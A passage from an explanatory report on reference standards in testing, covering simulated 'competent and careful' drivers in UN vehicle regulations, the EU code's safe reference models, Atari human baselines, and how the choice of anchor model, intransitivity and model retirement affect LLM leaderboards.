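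Neither the hand calculation nor the drone data shows which simulated driver is closer to a competent human. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested this on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the volunteer avoided it by braking. The researchers reconstructed the two cars' movements, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each simulated driver take over.

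With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash. The reaction-time model crashed in three of those 24. It never braked in four of the 38 cases, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human 27 times, with a median delay of half a second. The fuzzy safety model had no crashes but braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, by a median of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

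In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The reaction-time model responds 1.15 seconds after the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, however abrupt the cut-in is. Olleja and colleagues think real drivers respond faster when a situation is more urgent, as earlier research found for rear-end crashes.

The human drivers' perfect record is partly due to how the sample was selected, since it consists of near-crashes. However, only three of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started from were crashes, so leaving those out can't have made much difference. The researchers also excluded cases where distraction contributed, which fits the purpose because a careful driver isn't distracted.

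Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the group was average or slightly worse. If that is right, a "competent and careful" model should brake earlier than these drivers did, and the reaction-time model falls short of that description by more than half a second. A careful driver might brake early in some of the cases where the fuzzy safety model does, but probably wouldn't brake for a car two lanes away.

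A model that brakes too early can make the standard unreasonably strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the automated car, stays in its lane for a second or two, and then swerves in. The fuzzy safety model may slow down in response to the drift and so avoid the collision. A competent human who ignored the drift might crash, but the scenario would still count as preventable.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, built a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who never looks away. The model's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) simulates fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond to somebody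 else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

This comparison is more demanding than one with the people in those crashes, since nobody drives with perfect attention all the time. But Waymo chose the reference, built the simulations and made the system that passed.

### Regulation 185 keeps the phrase and drops the model

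Governments have since extended the standard to automated driving in general. In June 2026, the UNECE forum voted on the text of a new regulation, number 185. It isn't fully in place yet. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require an automated driving system to at least match a competent human driver. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the fuller wording in the January draft, which requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

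The rules don't prescribe one simulated driver to define that phrase. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Each manufacturer explains how it determined and applied the performance level, taking national differences into account. It might simulate a reference driver, as under Regulation 157, or describe how a competent driver would behave. The proposal favours neither approach, and manufacturers may combine them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance was still a draft, which the responsible working party would take up in September 2026.

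The manufacturer makes its argument in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

This change is reasonable because nobody has a validated driver model for everything an automated taxi has to deal with in a city, including cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks. Regulation 157's two simulated drivers cover only three situations, all involving a car ahead, and neither can steer.

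The drawback is that the reference is no longer frozen across manufacturers, since each can assume a different driver. An authority can reject a weak choice of driver, but it then has to judge the reference as well as the car.

### A safe reference model for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses an existing AI model as the standard instead of a simulated person. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter addresses *systemic risks* from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

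A developer may treat a model as a *safe reference model* for a particular risk under three conditions:

- the model was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office;
- the developer who wants to use it as a reference knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the code assumes if the developer made the model;
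- there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model is *similarly safe or safer* if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, knows of no difference between the models that would be expected to raise the risk, and finds that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The code allows a negligible margin of error and small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

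Unlike most tests in this field, the benchmark condition requires a candidate to score no higher than the reference, because the benchmarks measure capabilities that could be dangerous. If the reference correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses, a new model that scores 38% meets the condition and one that scores 60% does not.

The exemptions for a qualifying model mainly reduce outside scrutiny. For the risk in question, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent testing before release or give independent evaluators free access to the model afterwards. The developer still has to identify risks and explain to the AI Office why both sets of conditions hold.

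The exemption makes sense for a developer that releases many versions of one model, because a full outside evaluation of a slightly smaller or cheaper version would probably find little. But it is only as reliable as the reference's own record. A model that qualifies as a reference because it was already on the market may not have completed the full assessment, so the remaining conditions matter more. Small permitted increases could also add up if each model became the reference for the next.

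### Superhuman compared with whom?

Game-playing research shows how much depends on the person chosen as the standard. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DQN on 49 Atari video games. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so they put every game on one scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

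An agent that does no better than random button presses scores 0%, and one that matches the human scores 100%. The random player is a known policy that should fail. The human's score sets the standard and stays the same for every agent tested later, as a chatbot anchor's answers do.

The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played episodes of up to five minutes. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score was (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%.

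*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari Games?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposes human world records as the standard instead. The Breakout record is 864, so DQN's normalized score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7), or about 46%. Under the earlier standard, the same 401.2 points counted as thirteen times human performance.

Both numbers are correct, but they support different claims. The 1,327% shows that DQN learned to play much better than someone with two hours' practice, but not that it played better than any human could, which is what many people understand by "superhuman". The tester's lead over random play was also small, so each extra point in Breakout adds more than 3 percentage points to the normalised score, which exaggerates differences.

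Later programs closed the gap in Breakout. MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, scored 864, which is 100% on the scale set by the record and about 2,865% on the scale set by the tester.

### Whose standard, and how high?

The simulated driver in Regulation 157 defines acceptable performance, so regulators do not need to replace it with measurements of real drivers just because it is unrealistic. No group of people drives with a reaction time of exactly 1.15 seconds and never steers, and Olleja and colleagues found that neither of the two simulated drivers they tested behaved much like the humans in their sample.

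A standard for drivers doesn't have to describe an actual driver. The average covers drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and few people would want an automated car to be only as safe as that. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as competent and careful, however much data there is. Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean handling critical situations skillfully, so they prefer data from experienced drivers in emergencies. The reaction-time model drew on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Real data can still show that the resulting standard is wrong. The model crashed three times in situations that ordinary volunteers survived, which is good evidence that it isn't careful enough.

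More seriously, a standard can be set too low. Manufacturers benefit from a lenient reference and help write the rules, and a car that passes can carry an official approval however low the standard was. Even a human-based standard set in good faith may be too low for a machine that never gets tired. In the worked cut-in example, a car that reacted faster could avoid the crash, but the reaction-time model would not require it to. The simulated drivers also can't steer, so a collision that a human would have avoided by changing lanes may count as unpreventable.

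Defenders of a fixed model can reply that its weaknesses are at least visible. Olleja and colleagues could run the regulation's drivers on real near-crashes because the equations and parameters are public and free software implements them. Anyone who thinks 1.15 seconds is too slow can calculate what 0.75 seconds would change. The fuzzy safety model entered the regulation through an amendment, after the Joint Research Centre found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios.

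This reply is a good argument for publishing a simulated driver wherever one can be built, though it doesn't show that the current level is right. The phrase "competent and careful" is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to test against. Regulation 185 may need a standard that flexible for city streets. For cut-ins on a motorway, where the equations already exist, an authority could still ask every manufacturer to report its results against the same simulated driver, as well as against whichever one the manufacturer prefers.

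## Does a result against one reference predict other comparisons?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models without comparing them directly with each other. If model A wins more often against the anchor than model B does, the leaderboard lists A first, and most readers will assume that A would also beat B in a direct comparison. Researchers have tested this assumption with both language models and people as judges.

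### How a cycle arises

A judge is transitive on a single prompt if, whenever it prefers A's answer to B's and B's to C's, it also prefers A's to C's. Transitivity can also hold or fail for whole models, where "A beats B" means that A wins more than half of the comparisons across all prompts.

A perfectly consistent judge can still produce a cycle between whole models. Suppose it ranks three models' answers to three prompts like this:

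| Prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats model C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. If A is the anchor, C scores 67%, A 50% and B 33%, so C comes first and B last, even though B beats C on two of the three prompts. The order is A, B, C with B as the anchor and B, C, A with C as the anchor, so each model comes first under one of the three anchors.

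Social choice theorists have long known that majority votes can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the same effect may explain why a language model's own preferences look incoherent when researchers pool many of its choices. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats accuracy, running time, output length and similar measures as voters on models' results in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and finds that cycles are widespread.

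A judge can also be inconsistent on every prompt without producing a cycle between whole models. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half the prompts, and has exactly the opposite preferences on the other half, every win rate is 50%, so no model beats another overall.

An anchor can also give the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B in 55% of direct comparisons, B beats the anchor 70% of the time and A beats the anchor 60% of the time. These results are transitive, because A beats both B and the anchor, and B beats the anchor. Yet the leaderboard would list B above A. A stricter property called *strong stochastic transitivity* rules this out. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. In this example, A would have to beat the anchor at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter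 still, because it also fixes the exact win rates.

### Counting cycles

The classical test dates from work by Kendall and Smith, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to language models. A judge compares every pair among *n* items once. In any trio without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *s* wins is therefore the winner of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 such trios, and the remaining trios must be circular:

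number of circular trios = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Suppose five models have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of the 10 trios, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 have a clear winner and the other 2 are circular. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the number of circular trios divided by the largest possible number, which is 5 for five models, so here it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A judge that flipped coins would make about a quarter of all trios circular, since two of the eight possible outcomes for a trio are cycles.

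A judge can have a high coefficient and still produce a different ranking each time the procedure is run. For example, a judge that drew a new random order each day and stuck to it for every comparison that day would have a perfect coefficient of 1 every time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure and comparing the rankings. When they had three models rank people for housing and emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

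Testers can't calculate the coefficient from a leaderboard with a single anchor, because the calculation needs three systems that have all been compared with one another, and the candidates have only been compared with the anchor.

### Judges on single prompts

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of trios were circular, depending on the judge, meaning that summary A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Each document had 56 trios, so even these low rates left between a third and half of the documents with at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar also tried ranking methods that remove cycles, but these agreed with human rankings no better than plain win rates did.

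How often cycles occur depends heavily on the judge. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by a team mostly at University College London, tested 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

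The hard measure is the share of instructions on which a trio's three verdicts are inconsistent. For four chosen trios of models, it was between 4.0% and 8.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and between 21% and 23% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, it was highest when all three models were of similar quality. The measure also counts patterns with ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A ties with C. Without the tie band, the figures fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 2% or less for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so most inconsistencies were not outright cycles.

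The hard measure also misses differences in degree. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the measure treats a probability of 0.49 that A beats C the same as a probability of zero. A second, soft measure captures these differences. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each pair's win probability from the other two pairs, then averages the distance between the predicted probability and the judge's across the three pairs. The average distance was between 0.11 and 0.14 with GPT-4 Turbo and about 0.26 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

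Some of the inconsistency arises because judges react to the order of the answers. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences. Using both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44%. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning first made it less sensitive to order, but the number of instructions with inconsistent preferences rose from 68 to 153 in the trio of similar models.

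### Whole models

The London team found no outright cycle among the 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. They did find one with a single judgment in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over 805 instructions and balancing the order seems to remove nearly all cycles.

Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model remained. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so the four-point gap could be due to chance.

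The rankings still changed with the anchor. The team used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings had 61% of the models in the same positions. Counting exact positions may exaggerate the problem, because a move of one place counts the same as a move of ten. For example, swapping four separate pairs of neighbours would leave only 60% of the models in place but change the order of just 4 of the 190 possible pairs.

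As an alternative, the team ran a *round-robin tournament*, in which every model meets every other, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With the length correction already applied, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. The *Kendall correlation* is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 20 models, the increase means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. On the ordinary leaderboard, the length correction alone had reduced that number from 35 to 17, so answer length caused much more error than the single anchor did.

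### Human voters

A leaderboard might also be inaccurate because people's preferences don't fit a single score per model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair of models with at least three common opponents, they compared the direct result with the one implied by the pair's results against those opponents. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direct log-odds should rise one for one with the implied log-odds. For unrelated models, the slope was 0.99.

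The prediction was worse for related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against other models implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. With that factor, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The factor for versions falls to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win.

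Bakshi and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic that makes shared seeds useful. Two versions of a model share many qualities, so much of what makes voters like or dislike one answer applies equally to the other and cancels out. A small difference in quality then decides more of the votes. If the random part of a voter's liking has correlation ρ between two related models and zero between unrelated ones, the factor is 1/√(1 − ρ), so a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

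A developer who compares a new version with the old one by testing both against an unrelated anchor will probably underestimate how often users would prefer the better version. If the anchor is an older version of one candidate, the effect could change the ranking. A candidate that would otherwise win 60% of comparisons against the anchor would win about 63.5%, placing it ahead of an unrelated candidate whose 62% win rate is unaffected.

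However, the effect hardly changed the order of Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, and statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than those that don't. Early Arena data do contain some cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists one among three small models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B. One model still beat all the others in those data.

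For chatbots, then, the assumption behind anchors is roughly right on average over many prompts and opponents, but it can fail in games. Angliss and colleagues' Pokémon agents formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which no single score per agent could reproduce.

### Twenty-two anchors

Even if the assumption is roughly right, some anchors may work better than others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having 22 models answer the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version (500 hard questions and 250 creative writing tasks). Five language models each compared every pair of answers to the same prompt. The 231 pairs of models gave 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total.

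From these comparisons, they computed the ranking that each of the 22 models would have produced as the only anchor, and measured its Kendall correlation with the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, at 0.957, and the worst was o3, at 0.818. This means that, relative to the all-pairs ranking, the ranking anchored on Gemma reversed 5 of the 231 pairs of models and the one anchored on o3 reversed 21.

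The best anchors were mostly in the middle of the ranking, and those near the top and bottom did worse. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the set. A smaller repeat on AlpacaEval with 11 models gave a similar pattern, but its worst anchor was a weak model, Falcon 40B, at 0.600. The best two anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, reached 0.964.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025. Their paper gives two different ranges of agreement for DeepSeek-V3. The gap between the best and worst anchors is 0.19 in the text and in a summary table (0.562 to 0.371), but 0.257 in the table that lists every anchor (0.581 for Qwen3 32B to 0.324 for o3). This report uses the figures for individual anchors because they show which model each value belongs to. By those figures, about 21% of pairs were in the wrong order with the best anchor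 and 34% with the worst.

The all-pairs ranking agreed with the human one at only 0.495. Six of the 22 anchors matched the human ranking better than that, even though they were supposed to approximate the all-pairs method, which needs far more comparisons. For example, Qwen3 235B was among the worst anchors for reproducing the all-pairs ranking, at 0.844, but one of the best for matching the human ranking, at 0.571. A good anchor mainly reproduces the ranking the judge would produce with more comparisons. If the judge's rankings differ from people's, a better anchor can do little to correct the difference.

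According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with humans differed by 0.181 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly favours their claim, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But the standard deviations are also similar, at 0.057 across anchors with DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.07 across judges, so the conclusion seems fair.

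### Why a very strong or weak anchor does badly

A prompt helps to rank two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Suppose the judge reports only wins and losses, and a share *p* of the models beats the anchor on some prompt. The chance that a random model wins and another loses is *p*(1 − *p*), and it could happen either way round, so the share of pairs with different verdicts is about

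2p(1 − p)

If a fraction *p* of the models beat the anchor on a prompt, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen models beats it is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is one half. It falls to 18% if 10% of the models beat the anchor, and to zero if none do. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor, the chance would be zero on those prompts.

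Yet Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured *informativeness*, the average share of model pairs with different verdicts, at between 45.5% with o3 as the anchor and 61.1% with o3-mini. These values are high because the judge used five grades. If two models lose to o3, one clearly and the other slightly, their verdicts differ and the prompt counts as informative for that pair. For instance, if 60% of the models lose clearly and 40% lose slightly, no model beats the anchor, but 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the pairs have different verdicts.

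This information is useful only if the scoring rule keeps it. The study reduces the five grades to wins, ties and losses before ranking the models. Under that rule, o3's 500 one-sided prompts don't separate any pairs, and if ties are rare, the other 250 can each separate at most about half of them. Informativeness is then at most 17%, which helps explain why o3 did so badly. Arena-Hard's own scoring keeps some of the information by giving clear losses extra weight.

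Informativeness accounts for about 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking. Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same informativeness, at 57.6% and 57.8%, but one was among the worst anchors and the other was the best. The remaining variation could be chance, or some anchors may have unusual strengths and weaknesses, so that results against them don't predict results against other opponents.

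### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. Testers who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference need *n* informative prompts, where

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 0.05 in the denominator is the distance between 55% and an even split. Because the formula squares this distance, a larger one greatly reduces the number of informative prompts needed. A split of 60% to 40% would require only 153.

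Testers then have to divide 617 by the informativeness to get the total number of prompts they need, which is 1,012 at 61% and 1,372 at 45%. Arena-Hard's second version has 750 prompts. At 45%, about 338 of them would be informative, and the chance of detecting the difference would be about 58%, compared with about 69% at 61%.

A test that also uses the size of the difference between two verdicts does somewhat better. At the average informativeness of 54%, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' simulation needed 930 prompts with such a test and 1,143 without it. If the scoring keeps only wins and losses, the numbers are much larger:

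| Share of models that beat the anchor on each prompt | Informativeness | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,234 |
| 30% or 70% | 42% | 1,470 |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 3,428 |
| 5% or 95% | 9.5% | 6,495 |

More prompts don't necessarily make up for a poor anchor. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues increased the number of prompts, the average anchor's agreement with humans caught up with that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts, but o3's was still far lower at 750. So few prompts are informative with o3 as the anchor that the gap could still be noise, which thousands of prompts would remove. It could also be a lasting error from non-transitivity, and the study's results aren't enough to determine which.

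### What testers can do about it

Choosing an anchor from the middle of the group costs no more than choosing a bad one, and testers can find one with a small pilot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated informativeness from only 10 random prompts. With eight or more models in the pilot, the estimates correlated at 0.91 or higher with the full results, and the pilot always identified the worst anchors. They recommend publishing the anchor's informativeness with the scores. Arena-Hard's second version seems to use o3-mini, which was the most informative of the 22 anchors and reached 0.948 against the all-pairs ranking.

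In games, a reference of middling skill may be a less reliable guide to other comparisons. The London team cites research finding that cycles are most common among players of middling skill and rarer among very weak and very strong ones. Such a reference might separate the candidates well, but partly for reasons that have little to do with how they would do against other opponents.

Using several anchors reduces the risk of relying on an unrepresentative one. In the study, a single random anchor had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, and adding more anchors raised this gradually. But using a random anchor instead of the strongest model raised the correlation by 0.10, while extra anchors could add at most 0.08 to 0.92. Each extra anchor also requires as much testing as the first, so testers should replace a bad anchor before adding a second.

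Matched pairings compare models of similar strength, where comparisons are most useful. In the London team's method, a new model first meets a random model from the leaderboard. After each match, the software updates the new model's estimated strength and picks the opponent closest in strength that the model hasn't yet met. A leaderboard of 50 models takes six matches per newcomer instead of 49, and in the team's tests the rankings were nearly as good as those from a full round-robin. *PsychePass* (2026), which tests language models as therapists, pairs models with similar records over four rounds. It reports rankings very close to the round-robin's at about half the cost.

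In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank a model's answers to one task during training. They found that comparing answers with an anchor shows how far each one is from it but misses small differences between the answers themselves. So they use these comparisons only to seed a knockout tournament, keeping the top-ranked answers apart in the first round. With 16 answers, the two stages take about 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and are nearly as accurate.

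The drawback of matched pairings is that a model's opponents depend on which other models are entered. Adding models can change old scores, and a developer who wants to test a model privately needs answers from many other models instead of one. Matched pairings are therefore better suited to ranking a known group of models than to keeping a record over several years.

Many comparisons don't need an anchor. Comparing three models with each other takes three sets of judgments, the same as comparing each of them with an outside anchor, and it compares every pair directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise against an outside anchor for three models or fewer. If a researcher wants to know whether a new training method improves on an old one, the model trained with the old method is the natural reference. The result then measures the improvement directly, but is of little use for predicting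 how two other models would compare.

### A good anchor doesn't stay good

A large public leaderboard usually needs an anchor, but the advice to pick one from the middle of the ranking conflicts with the main reason for freezing it. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, a model is mediocre only relative to the group under test. If developers compare only the best models, the anchor has to be nearly as good, and they have to replace it with a stronger one as the models improve.

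Suppose half of the models on a leaderboard beat the anchor this year and 90% of a later group do. If the judge reports only wins and losses, informativeness falls from 50% to 18%, and testers need nearly three times as many prompts to tell two models apart. A stronger anchor can restore informativeness, but the new win rates are then not comparable with the previous year's. In the 2025 group, o3 was the worst anchor because it was the strongest model. In a group of later models, it could be close to the middle and work well until most new models beat it on nearly every prompt.

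## Can a reference be kept frozen?

Testers may have to replace an anchor because the candidates have improved so much that it no longer separates them. They can also lose an anchor that still separates the candidates well, either because the company that owns it withdraws it or because its behavior changes under the same name.

### What has to stay the same

A reference that responds live is the same policy from one test to the next only if the testers hold all of these fixed:

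- the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training;
- the prompt, including any instructions that the provider adds out of sight;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- the tools, such as a search engine or a chess program's opening book;
- the software that runs the policy;
- the hardware;
- the time limit, and any limit on the length of the output.

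If a judge compares the outputs, the same list applies to the judge.

The prompt alone can make a large difference, as Dubois and colleagues found when they told GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed.

Time limits are easier to overlook. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions*, asked language models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. His software ended any request that took longer than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. In an earlier version of the study, he had concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. He later gave 11 models one prompt and an output limit of 1,500 tokens (word fragments), and eight failed. With 8,000 tokens, all 11 returned valid output, but one took 77.7 seconds, so the original software would still have recorded a failure. Sarkar withdrew his conclusion, but he couldn't confirm that the time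 limit had caused the original failures because the provider had since retired the models he had called inaccessible.

If testers used one of these models as an opponent and counted its timeouts as losses, every candidate would get wins that had nothing to do with the model's ability.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

The best-known dispute about a reference's settings concerns a chess match. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64% with each draw counted as half a win.

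Each side had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where it stores positions it has already examined. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that these choices made the result hard to interpret. Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it, but the fixed minute per move prevented this. He said the hash table was far too small for so many threads, and hardly anyone had tested Stockfish with that many. The version was also a year old. Other critics noted that Stockfish had no opening book.

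A year later, DeepMind's paper in *Science* reported a new match of 1,000 games against the same version of Stockfish. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran 44 threads on 44 processor cores, with a 32-gigabyte hash table and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57.5% with draws counted as half a win. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book.

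The critics were right that the first match could not certify that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish at its best, but the later matches showed that AlphaZero was stronger. Its score fell from 64% to 57.5%, with standard errors of about 2.2 and 0.6 percentage points, so the drop is probably not luck. The drop can't be attributed to Stockfish's settings alone, because AlphaZero also had more time and slower games may produce more draws.

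A time limit also doesn't fix a program's strength unless the hardware is specified too. A search program examines roughly twice as many positions in a minute on a machine that is twice as fast, so "Stockfish 8 at one minute per move" is a stronger opponent on a faster computer. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of positions the program may examine per move. But this would again disable the program's time management, so they need to check that it still plays well.

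### Stored answers outlive the model

A stored answer has none of these problems, because nobody has to run the model again. Testers who use live models instead depend on how long companies keep those models available.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how long models remain available after publication. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts of biomedical papers and looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. These models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. For 3,715 of the mentions (41.6%), the model's actual or planned retirement date fell before the paper appeared or within two years afterward. Among mentions with a known retirement date, the average time from publication to retirement was 546 days, or about 18 months.

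Publishing a paper takes up much of the time that a model is available. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that mention it appeared after its retirement.

The 41.6% may rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues could count only retirements that companies had announced. GPT-4o had no announced retirement date, and if it were retired within two years of every paper that mentions it, the share would be about 56%. Most of these papers don't test anything against a frozen reference, but they rely on the same commercial models that benchmark developers use as anchors and judges. Most of those models would be retired too soon to serve as a reference for five years.

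Sarkar's study shows how quickly models can become unavailable. He measured eight models through one commercial provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and the provider withdrew four of them on 15 July. When he checked in August, ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study were no longer available.

These models were open, so somebody else could in principle still run them, but that might not restore the same reference. Sarkar had requested each model by name and couldn't verify which weights had answered, and another provider might use different software or settings.

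He kept 293 raw outputs, so anyone can still recompute how much repeated answers differed and how often they were correct. If he had kept only the summary scores, nobody could have checked half of the paper.

AlpacaEval's first anchor, text-davinci-003, has a similar history. According to Sarkar, two other researchers could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew the model. Its answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are saved, so a judge can still compare a new model's answers with them. But nobody can find out how text-davinci-003 would have answered a new instruction, or what it would have said if the candidate had replied.

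Testers who need a live opponent, negotiating partner or simulated customer should therefore choose one they can run themselves. This is easy for a simulated driver that consists of a few published equations. For a language model, it means keeping a copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

A stored answer can also become worse without changing. If an instruction asks for the current marathon world record, the answer may have been right when the testers stored it and wrong two years later. An up-to-date judge will then prefer most candidates' answers to the stored one. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists such changes among the reasons to update or retire a benchmark, since the meaning of a task or label can shift while the data stay fixed. Testers can reduce the problem for an anchor by leaving out questions whose answers are likely to change.

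### Why the same model gives different answers

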